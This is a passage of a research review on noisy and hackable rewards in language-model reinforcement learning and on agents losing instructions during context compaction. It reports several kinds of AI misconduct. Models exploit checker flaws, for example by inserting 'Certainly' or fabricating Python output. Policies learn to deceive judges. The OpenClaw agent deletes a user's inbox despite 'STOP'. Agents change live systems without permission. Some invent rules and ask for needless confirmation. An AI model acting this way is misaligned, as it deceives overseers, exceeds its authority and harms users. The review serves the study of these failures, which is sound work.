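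Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) studied noisy rewards for reasoning in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They reversed the rewards for every answer to some of the questions, according to Gupta and Joshi. When they did this for 40% of the questions, the average J was 0.2, yet Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 4.82% to 72.02%, compared with 75.85% without errors. At 50%, J was 0 and the model failed to learn.

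Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% of the questions had reversed rewards. J was 0.4, so the formula predicted slower learning but not collapse. Wu and colleagues also note that gains from noisy rewards on Qwen2.5, like those from random rewards, do not carry over to Llama or OLMo. Memorized test problems may have helped the Qwen model, but they can't explain the whole gain, because the same model failed to learn once half the questions had reversed rewards.

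The effect also depends on whether the errors cover whole groups or only individual rewards. In experiments by Plesner and colleagues that Gupta and Joshi summarize, reversing every reward in up to 15% of groups lowered scores by less than 2 points, while reversing 10% of individual rewards lowered them by 3.0 to 4.7. Tied groups may explain the difference. If every answer in a group fails, reversing all the rewards leaves the group tied and has no effect, but reversing only one gives a wrong answer a large advantage.

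False positives and false negatives can also do different amounts of harm at the same J. With J at 0.3, Rad and colleagues' model scored 14.6 when most errors were false positives and 16.0 when most were false negatives, compared with 20.8 without errors. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) found instead that false negatives did more harm when training OLMo3-7B to add and subtract decimal numbers. The model reached 93.5% accuracy with correct rewards, 87.4% when the checker randomly accepted half of the wrong answers, and 80.0% when it randomly rejected half of the right ones.

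The division by σ may account for both results. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time and J is 0.5. After the division, right answers lead wrong ones by 2.29 if all the errors are false negatives and by 1.01 if all are false positives. At 90% accuracy, the two figures swap. False positives would therefore do more harm on hard problems, like those of Rad and colleagues, and false negatives would do more harm once a model is usually right. Qwen3-1.7B, the other model Egashira and colleagues trained, doesn't fit this explanation well. It reached 82.2% with false positives and 84.1% with false negatives, though that difference is small.

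If a developer knows both error rates, replacing each reward r with (r − FP)/J corrects the average reward. With an FP of 30% and a J of 0.5, a reward of 1 becomes 1.4 and a reward of 0 becomes −0.6, so right answers average 1 and wrong ones average 0. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025) estimates one pair of error rates from a small labeled set and assumes that J is positive. Gupta and Joshi report gains of up to 6.7 points on math from this approach. The correction has to come after GRPO's normalization, which would otherwise cancel it. It also magnifies noise as J approaches zero. Nobody has tested it against errors that the policy can learn to trigger.

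### Errors that a policy can learn to trigger

The rate of a systematic error can change during training, unlike the rate of a random one. Suppose the coding assistant's checker accepts any program that contains a certain comment and judges all other programs correctly. At first, half of the programs work, and 2% of both working and broken programs contain the comment. FP is 2% and J is 0.98, so the checker looks excellent. But a program with the comment always earns 1, while the others earn 0.5 on average, so training makes the comment more common. Once every program contains it, FP is 100% and J is 0.

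Egashira and colleagues added errors of this kind to a correct checker for their arithmetic problems. The table gives each model's accuracy after up to 500 training steps.

| Checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% |
| Correct | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Rejects right answers in a common math format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
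| Accepts any answer that contains "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer that contains "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

The models learned to avoid the format that the checker wrongly rejected, so the error did little harm. Even a checker that rejected every answer in English only delayed learning. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo learned to confuse the language detector.

False positives caused two kinds of failure. When "Certainly" earned the reward, both models improved, then plateaued well below the accuracy they reached with correct rewards. They usually put the word in front of ordinary reasoning. Once nearly every answer contained it, nearly every answer earned 1, and groups of answers with equal rewards gave the models little to learn from. With "python", accuracy collapsed because the models wrote Python code they could not run and made up its output, so training reinforced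 a method that gave wrong answers.

### Why some rewarded features cause collapse

Egashira and colleagues compare such features by their conditional advantage, which is the average advantage a perfect checker would give the answers containing the feature. Suppose four of eight answers are right, so that a perfect checker gives each right answer an advantage of 1 and each wrong one −1. A phrase that appears in three right answers and one wrong one has a conditional advantage of 0.5, and reversing those counts makes it −0.5.

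They then trained dozens of models, each with a checker that accepted any answer containing one particular three-word phrase. These four cases illustrate the pattern:

| Rewarded phrase | Conditional advantage | Share of answers before training | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| "add the first" | 0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| "let me verify" | −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
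| "reason step by" | −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Phrases that usually accompanied right answers led to a plateau. Those that usually accompanied wrong answers led to collapse if they were common at first, but tended to disappear if they were rare. Each problem has a group of four answers, so a phrase that appears in 5.9% of answers occurs in about 22% of groups, while one that appears in 12.8% occurs in about 42%. In groups without the phrase, the reward still favors right answers, which makes a phrase associated with wrong ones less common.

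How reliably a feature triggers the false reward also matters. When "python" triggered it only half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a correct checker. Once a model is right more than half the time, solving the problems yields more reward than a shortcut that works half the time. Both models started well below that level, so they must have improved at solving the problems before the shortcut could spread. When "python" triggered the false reward 80% of the time, the shortcut greatly delayed learning but no longer caused a full collapse.

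The checker's initial error rate predicted these outcomes poorly. In one experiment, Egashira and colleagues made the checker reject near misses on one side of the right answer. This reduced false positives at the start but made the final results worse, probably because the reward now pushed the models to consistently overestimate or underestimate.

Using a correct checker for one training step in ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing collapse required using it for every other step. In most cases the models kept producing the rewarded feature and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The outcomes were similar across three random seeds and in a 32-billion-parameter model. However, these errors were planted in a single arithmetic task, and real checkers may have several faults that interact. Gupta and Joshi point out that no equivalent of the J formula exists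 for errors a policy can trigger, although older work on corrupted reward channels offers a starting point.

### Collapse under real judges

Language-model judges can cause the same collapse even when no one plants an error. Gupta and Joshi describe a 2025 training run by Zhao and colleagues in which over 94% of the policy's outputs shrank to an empty opening phrase that the judge accepted as a correct answer. With another judge, five of ten runs on math problems collapsed within about 170 steps, mostly into empty outputs.

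In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) found a failure that is much harder to detect than empty outputs. They treated the scores of a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as the gold standard and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce them. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others reasoned first. After training, both kinds agreed with the gold-standard judge to a similar extent on a fixed test set.

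Policies trained with the non-reasoning judges earned higher and higher rewards while their gold-standard scores fell, as in the experiments of Gao and colleagues. Policies trained with the reasoning judges also earned high gold-standard scores, but when the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to deceive the gold-standard judge as well.

The deception also worked on a judge that was not used in training. A Llama-3.1-8B policy trained this way won about 90% of creative-writing comparisons against Gemini 2.0 Flash on Arena-Hard-V2, a benchmark that uses GPT-4.1 as its judge. The policy ranked above much stronger models such as o4-mini. A high score from a second, stronger judge is therefore weak evidence that a policy has improved.

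The reasoning judges produced these results only when they were trained with access to the gold-standard judge's reasoning. They may have learned its weaknesses along with its standards, which would help explain why the same policies could fool both.

### Which errors reach new questions

In these collapses, the policy could use the same feature in response to any prompt. A judge can also make errors that concern only one question or subject. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) used 814 training runs to study how far such errors spread. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". An accepted answer earned 1, a rejected answer 0, and "I don't know" 0.5. They used 750 training questions in each run and tested the models on new ones.

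When a grader's errors followed no pattern, the model learned them only for the questions it trained on. In one experiment, the grader accepted an arbitrary 35% of wrong answers. After training, the grader accepted 83% to 85% of the model's wrong answers to the training questions, because the model had memorized which ones would be accepted. On new questions, the grader accepted 35% to 36% of its wrong answers, as expected by chance. Memorization may also help explain why Qwen2.5-7B could learn math with the grading reversed on 40% of its questions. It may have memorized the bad lessons for individual questions and generalized from the rest.

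Correct knowledge didn't carry over much to new questions either. Training with an answer key or a much stronger judge corrected only about one additional answer per hundred new questions.

Errors about a whole category of questions did spread to questions outside the training set. The training set contained 12 questions about the capitals of former states, such as the Roman Republic, that Llama had answered correctly. A strict judge rejected 11 of those answers. It gave "Rome" a 0.96 probability of being correct, but its threshold for accepting an answer was 0.98. After training, Llama was tested on other former-state capitals it had previously known, and it said "I don't know" to 98% of the questions. It still answered questions about present-day capitals.

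To confirm the cause, Yue and Vance changed only the 12 verdicts. With a grader that accepted about as many answers as the answer key would, Llama refused 5% of the new former-state questions when the grader accepted all 12 answers and 90% when it rejected them all. The 12 verdicts cover 1.6% of the training questions, so they barely affect the grader's overall J.

The model could still name the capitals. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it correctly answered 94% of the questions it had been refusing. It also withheld most of the former-state answers that the judge would have accepted. The problem didn't show in overall accuracy or refusal rates, because the model answered more questions in other categories. A majority vote of five judges didn't prevent the problem, because the judges made the same mistakes.

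Features of an answer's form, such as its length, spread too. When a grader favored long answers, the model gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. A grader's error therefore seems to spread if it depends on something the model can recognize in a new prompt or reproduce in a new answer.

### A leaky test suite that did little harm

Unit tests for code often accept wrong programs, and they accept the same ones every time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) measured the effect of these errors in a preregistered experiment. Zhang trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 Python tasks, using either the original tests, about three per task, or a separate set of about 105 per task. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each set of tests.

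The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But on held-out tasks, models trained with the larger set of tests scored only 0.20 points higher than those trained with the original tests, and the difference was probably no more than 0.75 points. Both groups improved over the original model. Zhang examined the 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs and found real bugs in about 48% of them. In the rest, the two sets of tests disagreed, but no bug was confirmed.

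The policy did not learn to seek out the weak tests. The share of wrongly rewarded programs stayed the same during training, and the untrained model had already written the same kinds of wrong programs. The errors differed from task to task, so apparently no single trick worked everywhere. This fits Yue and Vance's finding that errors about single answers don't spread.

Zhang also predicted where the false rewards would occur by sampling 16 programs per task from the untrained model and running both sets of tests on them. The predicted and actual amounts of false reward had a rank correlation of 0.80. The results cover models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on short tasks. A more capable model might find patterns in the tests that these models missed.

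### Agents that did better with more accurate judges

Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, found that reward quality had a larger effect. They used rewards from four sources to train a 7-billion-parameter agent to operate Android apps. The table shows each source's agreement with human labels and the agent's best success rate when trained on that source's rewards.

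| Source of the reward | Accuracy | Success on easy tasks | Success on all 116 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based checker | 94.6% | 54.6% | 36.8% |
| GPT-5-mini | 92.2% | 45.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.8% | 42.6% | 27.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 88.8% | 39.9% | 26.4% |

The final tests also used the benchmark's rule-based checker, which may have favored the agent that trained with it. The three language-model judges still follow the same order, but three judges are too few to establish a general relationship.

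GPT-5.2 and Qwen were equally accurate but made different errors. When GPT-5.2 judged an attempt successful, it was right 93.7% of the time, compared with 80.2% for Qwen. The agent trained with GPT-5.2 did slightly better, which suggests that false positives are more harmful than false negatives. But this comparison used the best version saved during each run, and at the end of training the two agents tied on the full set of tasks.

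Judge errors may have mattered more here than in Zhang's experiment because of the type of false positive involved. In a separate comparison of judging prompts, Wang and colleagues found that Qwen's most persistent errors were usually false positives. Qwen often accepted attempts that were only partly complete or that ignored a condition, such as the requirement to choose the nearest parking lot. An agent could learn from such verdicts to stop early in any app, although the researchers did not check whether it did.

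Faulty checks are also common in the artificial environments that developers use to train terminal agents, which work by typing commands. Yao, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents*, reviewed the environments released with TMax and found problems such as weak or mismatched checks in more than 60% of them. They removed the faulty environments and those that a stronger model could not solve in two attempts, then added a penalty for repeating unproductive actions. Training on the remaining environments, fewer than 30% of the originals, produced average gains 106% larger on one benchmark and 30% larger on another. Because the method combines all three changes, these figures don't show how much of the improvement came from correcting the rewards.

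## Can a model stand in for its own missing judge?

The faulty checkers in the previous section were at least separate from the policy. When a training problem has no answer key, tests or trusted judge, developers can build the reward from the policy's own answers, usually by majority vote. The policy answers a problem several times, and each attempt that matches the most common answer earns a reward of 1.

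### What a majority vote reinforces

Suppose a model attempts a math problem eight times and gets 12 in five attempts, 15 in two and 9 in one. The table compares the GRPO advantages under a majority vote with those under a real answer key.

| Answer | Majority vote | Answer key, if 12 is right | Answer key, if 15 is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (five attempts) | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 (two attempts) | −1.29 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
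| 9 (one attempt) | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If 12 is right, the vote produces the same update as the answer key. If the right answer is 15, the vote still makes 12 more likely and penalizes 15 as much as it penalizes 9.

Sampling more answers doesn't solve this. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes between errors caused by small samples and errors that occur because the model's most probable answer is wrong. If the model answers 12 half the time and the correct answer, 15, less often, a larger sample only makes 12 more likely to win the vote.

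Some developers instead reward the model's confidence, for example by scoring answers higher when the model predicted their words with little uncertainty (low entropy). According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), this works only if the model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness. Even then, training can break that correlation, leaving the model overconfident and worse at reasoning.

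*SpeCal* (Tang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared these rewards on six math benchmarks. Two entropy rewards raised the average score of Qwen3-8B-Base from 29.5% to 37.2% and 40.2%, while majority voting raised it to 42.7%. On a Llama model trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1, the same entropy rewards lowered the score from 37.7% to about 22%, but majority voting raised it to 47.9%.

### Early gains and later collapse

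Training on majority-vote answers can improve a model nearly as much as training with an answer key. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) collects earlier results for several methods. In six comparisons without training on the test questions, majority voting achieved between 55% and 100% of the improvement from training on true answers.

*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) describes how, with longer training, accuracy usually improves at first, then falls while the self-assigned reward keeps rising. In the extreme, the model gives the same answer to every problem and earns a perfect reward because every vote is unanimous. All the answers in a group then receive the same reward, so under GRPO the reward can no longer move the model away from that one answer.

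In May 2026, Wang, Lu and colleagues tested whether wrong votes cause the decline (*When Self-Belief Misleads*). They trained three Qwen3 models on about 17,400 math problems using true answers, majority votes, or majority votes with the wrong ones masked. With ordinary majority votes, performance improved early and then fell sharply, and the votes became less accurate before the drop. Masking the wrong votes stabilized training.

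This is good evidence that wrong votes drive the collapse. Masking isn't a practical remedy, since the researchers needed the true answers to know which votes to mask. The result also doesn't show whether each wrong vote mainly harms its own problem or the errors combine across problems, because masking would interrupt either process. For example, if a model begins to answer 12 to every problem, the mask removes nearly all the votes for 12.

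### How problems pull one another toward one answer

Ding (October 2026) argues that the errors combine. The argument starts from a finding by He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, that training on 128 or fewer problems was stable but training on 512 or more consistently led to reward hacking. If training on each problem only strengthened the answer the model already favored for that problem, the number of problems should not matter.

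In Ding's simplified model, every problem has two possible answers, which one can call yes and no. The policy samples three answers per problem, and the average push toward yes is

push = p(1 − p)(2p − 1)

where p is the current probability of yes. The push is positive when p is above 0.5 and negative when it is below, so each problem moves toward the answer it already favors. All the problems also share a parameter that moves every answer in the same direction. In a language model, this could be a preference for a certain number or format.

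If two problems have p at 0.6 and 0.4, their pushes are 0.048 and −0.048, which cancel in the shared parameter. If a random fluctuation raises the probabilities to 0.65 and 0.45, the pushes become 0.068 and −0.025. Their sum is a push toward yes, which enlarges the fluctuation. For two confident problems, at 0.9 and 0.1, a similar fluctuation to 0.92 and 0.12 gives pushes of 0.062 and −0.080, and their sum is a push back toward balance. Fluctuations grow when the two probabilities start between about 0.21 and 0.79, and shrink when they start outside that range.

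Whether the model collapses depends on a race. Each problem's own parameters receive only 1/N of the training signal when there are N problems, while the shared parameter receives signal from all of them. With more problems, each one takes longer to become confident, and the shared drift has more time to grow. The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c = ln(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random imbalance, λ is the strength of the shared parameter's effect, and G is larger when the model starts out less certain. Ding derived four predictions and tested them in simulations.

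| Prediction | Result in simulation |
|---|---|
| Collapse begins abruptly above a critical number of problems | Its probability rose from 0 to 1 as the number of problems grew three- to fourfold |
| The critical number is proportional to 1/λ², with a small correction | The fitted exponent was −2.22 |
| Batch size has only a logarithmic effect | A 16-fold larger batch raised the critical number from 355 to 765 |
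| A model that starts out confident on every problem never collapses | No problem changed its answer, even in runs ten times as long |

### Removing the shared direction

Ding then trained a small transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. One version ran the network twice, swapping the two halves the second time, and subtracted the second output from the first, so any change that pushed all answers toward yes canceled out. None of its 168 runs collapsed. Ding then used an adjustable bias to restore the shared push, and 335 of 336 runs collapsed when the push was at least moderately strong. The bias left the network's other couplings between problems almost unchanged, so this is strong evidence that a shared direction caused the collapse in this task.

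The theory was much worse at forecasting individual cases. Ding measured each network before training and predicted whether most runs with a given setup would collapse. The forecasts were right for 71% of setups, but always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. Nearly all the errors were collapses that the theory failed to predict, partly because the couplings between problems change during training. However, they changed little in one network that started with a G of 0.000, which should have made it safe, and it still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

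Ding tested a proposed remedy, a bonus for keeping yes and no answers balanced across the batch. It stopped the network from giving one answer to everything, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on an arbitrary rule that produced both answers equally often.

Ding did not test pretrained language models, but *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) offers some evidence from one. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on 64 ten-option questions, answering each with a single letter, and its answers to most of them settled on the same letter. However, a preference for one letter is easy to learn because all the questions share the same answer letters, and it may be less of a danger when each problem has its own numerical answer.

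### How wrong votes can cancel out

In October 2026, Wilson and colleagues reported that wrong majority votes can still produce nearly the right average update. Training adds up the gradients from a whole batch of problems before changing the weights. With batches of 64 or more, a problem's own gradient accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, they examined 76 problems on which the majority was wrong. They estimated that the majority-vote update would still increase the expected true reward on 82% of them, because the other problems outweighed the wrong vote.

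The cosine between two updates is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and negative if they conflict. In each of five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, the cosine between the average majority-vote update and the average answer-key update was 1, within the margin of error, after correction for sampling noise.

This works only if the errors on different problems don't all point the same way. Suppose each of 256 problems contributes one unit of useful change in a common direction and one unit of error in a random direction. The useful changes add up to 256, but the errors add up to only about 16, the square root of 256. If all the errors pointed the same way, they would also add up to 256, and a larger batch wouldn't help.

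To test this condition, Wilson and colleagues corrupted correct rewards for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, either by reversing some at random or by reversing those for the longest right answers and the shortest wrong ones.

| Share of rewards reversed | Cosine, random reversals | Cosine, reversals by length |
|---|---|---|
| About 10% | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| About 20% | 1.01 | 0.29 |
| About 30% | 1.04 | −0.13 |

Sampling error can push the estimates slightly above 1. Random reversals only shrink the average update, in line with the J formula, but reversals that all follow the same rule turn it away from the correct direction. At 30%, these rule-based reversals point the update partly backward.

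The votes also need to be current. After 20 training steps, Wilson and colleagues relabeled the model's answers with the majority answers of the original, untrained model. These old labels were nearly as accurate as fresh votes (right on 33% of problems, compared with 35%), but they delivered only 63% of the answer-key update, compared with 98% for fresh votes.

Even with fresh votes, the model ended up less accurate than one trained with the answer key. Over 20 steps, the accuracy of its majority answer on MATH-500 rose from 74.7% to 77.2%, compared with 84.5% for the model trained with the key.

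### Short runs and long runs

Ding and Wilson and colleagues agree that wrong votes are dangerous when they push many problems in the same direction. Their results differ mainly on whether this happens, and the length of training may explain much of the difference. Wilson and colleagues trained one model for 26 steps, covering less than a quarter of its 29,000 problems. Wang and colleagues, who saw collapse, trained for about 540 steps, going through their whole dataset twice.

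Even in the short run, errors accumulated slightly faster between steps 3 and 11 than they would have if the errors at each step were unrelated. Ding's theory describes how a small shared error like this could grow. But neither paper tracks the direction of the errors while a language model collapses, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

Their findings on size don't conflict either, because they concern different quantities. A larger batch helps unrelated errors cancel within one update, whereas in Ding's model a larger training set gives a shared error more time to grow before answers to the problems become confident.

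### Filtering and reweighting the votes

Wang and colleagues turned their masking experiment into a method called CARE, which needs true answers for 20% of the problems. One small classifier estimates which votes are reliable, and another estimates where a true answer would change the update most. For the larger models, CARE keeps the quarter of votes rated most reliable, requests true answers for the 20% of problems the second classifier ranks highest, and discards the rest.

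SpeCal, a method from Tang and colleagues, doesn't need ground-truth answers. It uses the policy's hidden states to give more weight to groups of answers that vary moderately, and to individual answers whose hidden states resemble those of the others.

In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) instead hold a second vote after temporarily making the model's most confident choices less likely. They choose the answer with the highest harmonic mean of its two vote shares, which favors answers that do well in both rounds. In the example above, 12 beat 15 by five votes to two. If 12 received one of eight votes in the second round and 15 received three, their harmonic means would be 0.21 and 0.30, so 15 would become the label.

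All three groups tested their methods on Qwen3-8B-Base, though with different training data and benchmarks.

| Method | Majority vote | With the method | All true answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARE | 36.5% | 43.6% | 44.6% |
| SpeCal | 42.7% | 45.6% | 46.7% |
| Dual Consensus | 50.2% | 50.9% | 53.5% |

CARE closed most of the gap to full supervision, but true answers alone don't explain its success. When Wang and colleagues supplied true answers for a random 20% of problems and kept the majority votes for the rest, the score was 35.5%, slightly worse than with no true answers. Training only on the problems with true answers worked better than also training on the unfiltered votes.

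## What does an agent do when its instructions drop out of its context?

After training, a language-model agent receives its goal as text, and it can lose part of that text in the middle of a task. Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, described an apparent case on February 23, 2026. Yue had given OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can manage email, access to a real inbox. According to Goldman's Fortune article *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), the agent deleted the entire inbox without asking for confirmation. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only an attempt to delete emails.

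Yue asked the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and ended the instruction with "don't action until I tell you to" (Willison, 2026). A screenshot shows the agent running commands to delete old messages while Yue typed "Do not do that" and, two minutes later, "STOP OPENCLAW". Yue couldn't stop the agent from a phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it.

The only explanation of the cause comes from Yue herself. The same workflow had worked for weeks on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, which replaces an agent's working history with a shorter summary. Yue said the agent lost the original instruction during compaction. In a reply quoted in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she added that she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find, but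 might have missed one.

A lost instruction also wouldn't explain why the agent kept deleting after it received new messages telling it to stop. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Overstep One in Five* (2026) reports that the agent later told Yue it remembered the rule and had violated it. But Yue's question had just repeated the rule, so the answer doesn't show whether the rule was still in the agent's context during the deletions.

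### How compaction keeps a task and loses its conditions

As an agent works, its context window fills with the user's request, the model's earlier messages and the output of its tools. When the window is 90% to 95% full, the software around the model usually asks a model to summarize the work so far, discards the history and continues from the summary (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026, *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*).

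In the earlier notation, compaction leaves the policy π(y | x) unchanged but replaces its input x. If the new x leaves out a condition, that condition can no longer affect the agent's choices, even though the user never withdrew it. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compacted histories of about 100,000 tokens into summaries that were 182 times shorter on average.

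Wang and colleagues use the term "side constraint" for a requirement that governs how an agent carries out a task and continues to apply in later steps. An agent that loses a side constraint still has its task to do, unlike one that never received a task, and may show no sign that anything is missing.

### A reconstruction of the inbox

To test whether compaction could cause such deletions, Wang and colleagues built an inbox of 460 emails, about 157,000 tokens. They asked an agent based on gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The software compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, and a scripted user then sent a message, such as "Keep going," that did not approve any deletions.

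The researchers produced 20 summaries and continued from each one with five different phrases, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction, but it deleted emails in 30 of the 100 sessions afterward. In 28 of those 30, the constraint was missing from the summary.

Many agents behaved well without the constraint. Agents made deletions in 28 of the 75 sessions where it was missing (37%) and in two of the 25 where it was present (8%). Each summary appears in five sessions, so these figures are less certain than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

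Repeating the constraint in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote something resembling an approval and then deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time. The summaries may have contributed, since at least one had redefined the task as deleting promotional emails and spam. That description was wrong as well as incomplete, and a reminder to wait for approval would not have corrected it.

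### Is the cause a shorter context or a missing rule?

Compaction removes much more than the user's rules, so an agent might misbehave afterward because it has lost the rules or because it has lost track of its earlier work. In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated these explanations by giving each agent one of three versions of its context. They used four simulated tasks and five models, with 100 runs per version.

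| Context | Shortened? | Rules present? | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full history | No | Yes | 0% |
| Faithful summary | Yes | Yes | 0% |
| Summary without the rules | Yes | No | 87% |

Violations stayed at zero with the faithful summary, which is shorter than the full history but keeps the same rules. They rose to 87% with the other summary, which leaves the rules out. The tasks, tools and models were the same throughout, so the missing rules, rather than the shorter context, must account for the difference.

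In one task, the user asked the agent to prepare a plan for undoing a faulty software release. The agent was not allowed to change the live system and had to wait for the release owner if a preliminary check failed. The check always failed. A model called hy4-preview restored an earlier version on the live system when it had a summary that mentioned only the goal, the failed check and that an earlier version was available. When the summary included the rules, the model asked the release owner for permission.

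The 87% figure is higher than one should expect in general, because Ying and colleagues chose those four tasks from ten for having produced many violations. Across all ten, agents without the rules broke them in 62% of runs. The rate ranged from 20%, when the forbidden action was granting someone special access, to 100%, for the software release. The researchers also removed the rules deliberately, so the experiment measures what happens after a rule disappears, not how often compaction removes one.

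Keeping the rules did not always prevent violations either. In an earlier experiment with six other tasks, agents that had the full rules and an opportunity to break them did so in 9% of runs. (Agents can also drift beyond instructions that are still in front of them, as they did in 19.2% of runs on AuthorizationBench, according to SmarterArticles.)

### What takes the place of a missing rule

Without the rule, the agent's behavior depends on the rest of its context and on the habits it learned in training. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) shows how much these habits matter by testing seven models with nine rules. Five were company policies, such as emailing only internal addresses or spending no more than $100. Four were safety rules that models often follow without instructions, such as not disclosing a customer's Social Security number.

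No model broke the rule when it was in the full context. After compaction, models broke the company policies in 50% of runs but the safety rules in only about 6%. No model disclosed a Social Security number. Training had apparently put the safety rules into the weights, which compaction doesn't change, while the company policies existed only in the context.

The model that writes the summary acts as an upstream component because it determines which rules the agent receives. Chen had three models write summaries for one another and measured violations of the company policies in 15 runs per combination.

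| Summary written by | DeepSeek-V4-Flash acts | GLM-5.1 acts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM-5.1 | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM rarely broke a rule when it worked from its own summaries, but it broke one in about half of its runs when it worked from another model's. Chen concludes that violations depend on the model that writes the summary, not the one that acts. The summarizing model's effect is well supported, but the acting model also seems to matter, since the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% across acting models.

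### What real coding sessions lose

Salle and colleagues studied 44 real sessions between people and a coding agent. They used a language model to extract 269 constraints that users had stated before a compaction, and a judge checked whether the next summary included each one. The table shows three of their seven categories, with invented examples.

| Kind of constraint | Example | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
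| What to build | Add a password-reset page | 6.2% |
| How to work | Run the tests before each commit | 35.9% |
| What to leave alone | Don't touch the billing code | 36.8% |

Across all categories, the summaries lost 19% of the constraints, or 24.5% according to a second judge from a different model family.

Salle and colleagues point out that an agent can infer from the product what to build, but not what to avoid. After compaction, a coding agent can open the half-finished password-reset page and work out what the user wanted. But if the user had also told it not to touch the billing code, it couldn't learn that from reading the code.

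This explains why losing a limit on scope does more lasting damage than losing a feature requirement. It doesn't fully explain why summaries drop such limits more often, because the judge looked only at the summaries, not the files. Salle and colleagues suggest this happens because a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and it can continue without the limits.

Repeated compaction makes the losses worse. ProgramBench, a benchmark in which agents rebuild an existing program, includes three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65, even though the instructions for writing the summaries explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Each summary builds on the previous one, so later summaries have no source from which to recover a dropped rule.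 The models that compacted most often may also have dropped the most rules, which could explain part of the increase.

A benchmark score may not reflect any of this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether their contexts were compacted early or late. Salle and colleagues also couldn't tell whether losing the rules led to cheating, because the cheating they observed began before the first compaction.

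Wang and colleagues found much heavier losses when they inserted a constraint at the start of a long history, with the compacted text keeping only 17% of these constraints on average. The test was harsher, partly because most of the histories combined many separate sessions, and partly because two of the compaction methods did not use a language model to write a summary and kept almost no constraints.

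The position of a constraint also strongly affected whether it survived compaction. In records of agents using tools, one compactor kept 36% of the constraints in the first user message, 57% of those in the middle and 80% of those in the last message. A rule that the user states once, at the start of a long session, is therefore especially likely to be lost.

### Summaries that add rules or permissions

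Compaction can also corrupt a specification by adding to it. Chu (2026), in *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, examined summaries from two small open models on simulated office and coding tasks. Between 1.2% and 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction nobody had imposed, and between 0.1% and 1.3% contained a permission nobody had given or that someone had withdrawn. In one case, a manager approved a change and then withdrew the approval, but the summary still listed the change as approved.

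Chu measured the effect of these sentences by returning the simulation to the moment of compaction and rerunning the agent with neutral text in place of the false sentence. Replacing false permissions reduced unauthorized actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs. Chu chose this combined analysis after seeing the data, and a later set showed a smaller drop, from 17 to 11 in 48 runs.

Replacing invented restrictions had little effect in the main planned test. Agents still asked for unnecessary confirmation in 119 of 148 runs, compared with 126 before. Many of these restrictions had appeared after the agent was refused permission to act on the wrong target. Removing the false rule didn't tell the agent what it could do, including which target was correct. Giving it that information stopped most of the unnecessary requests.

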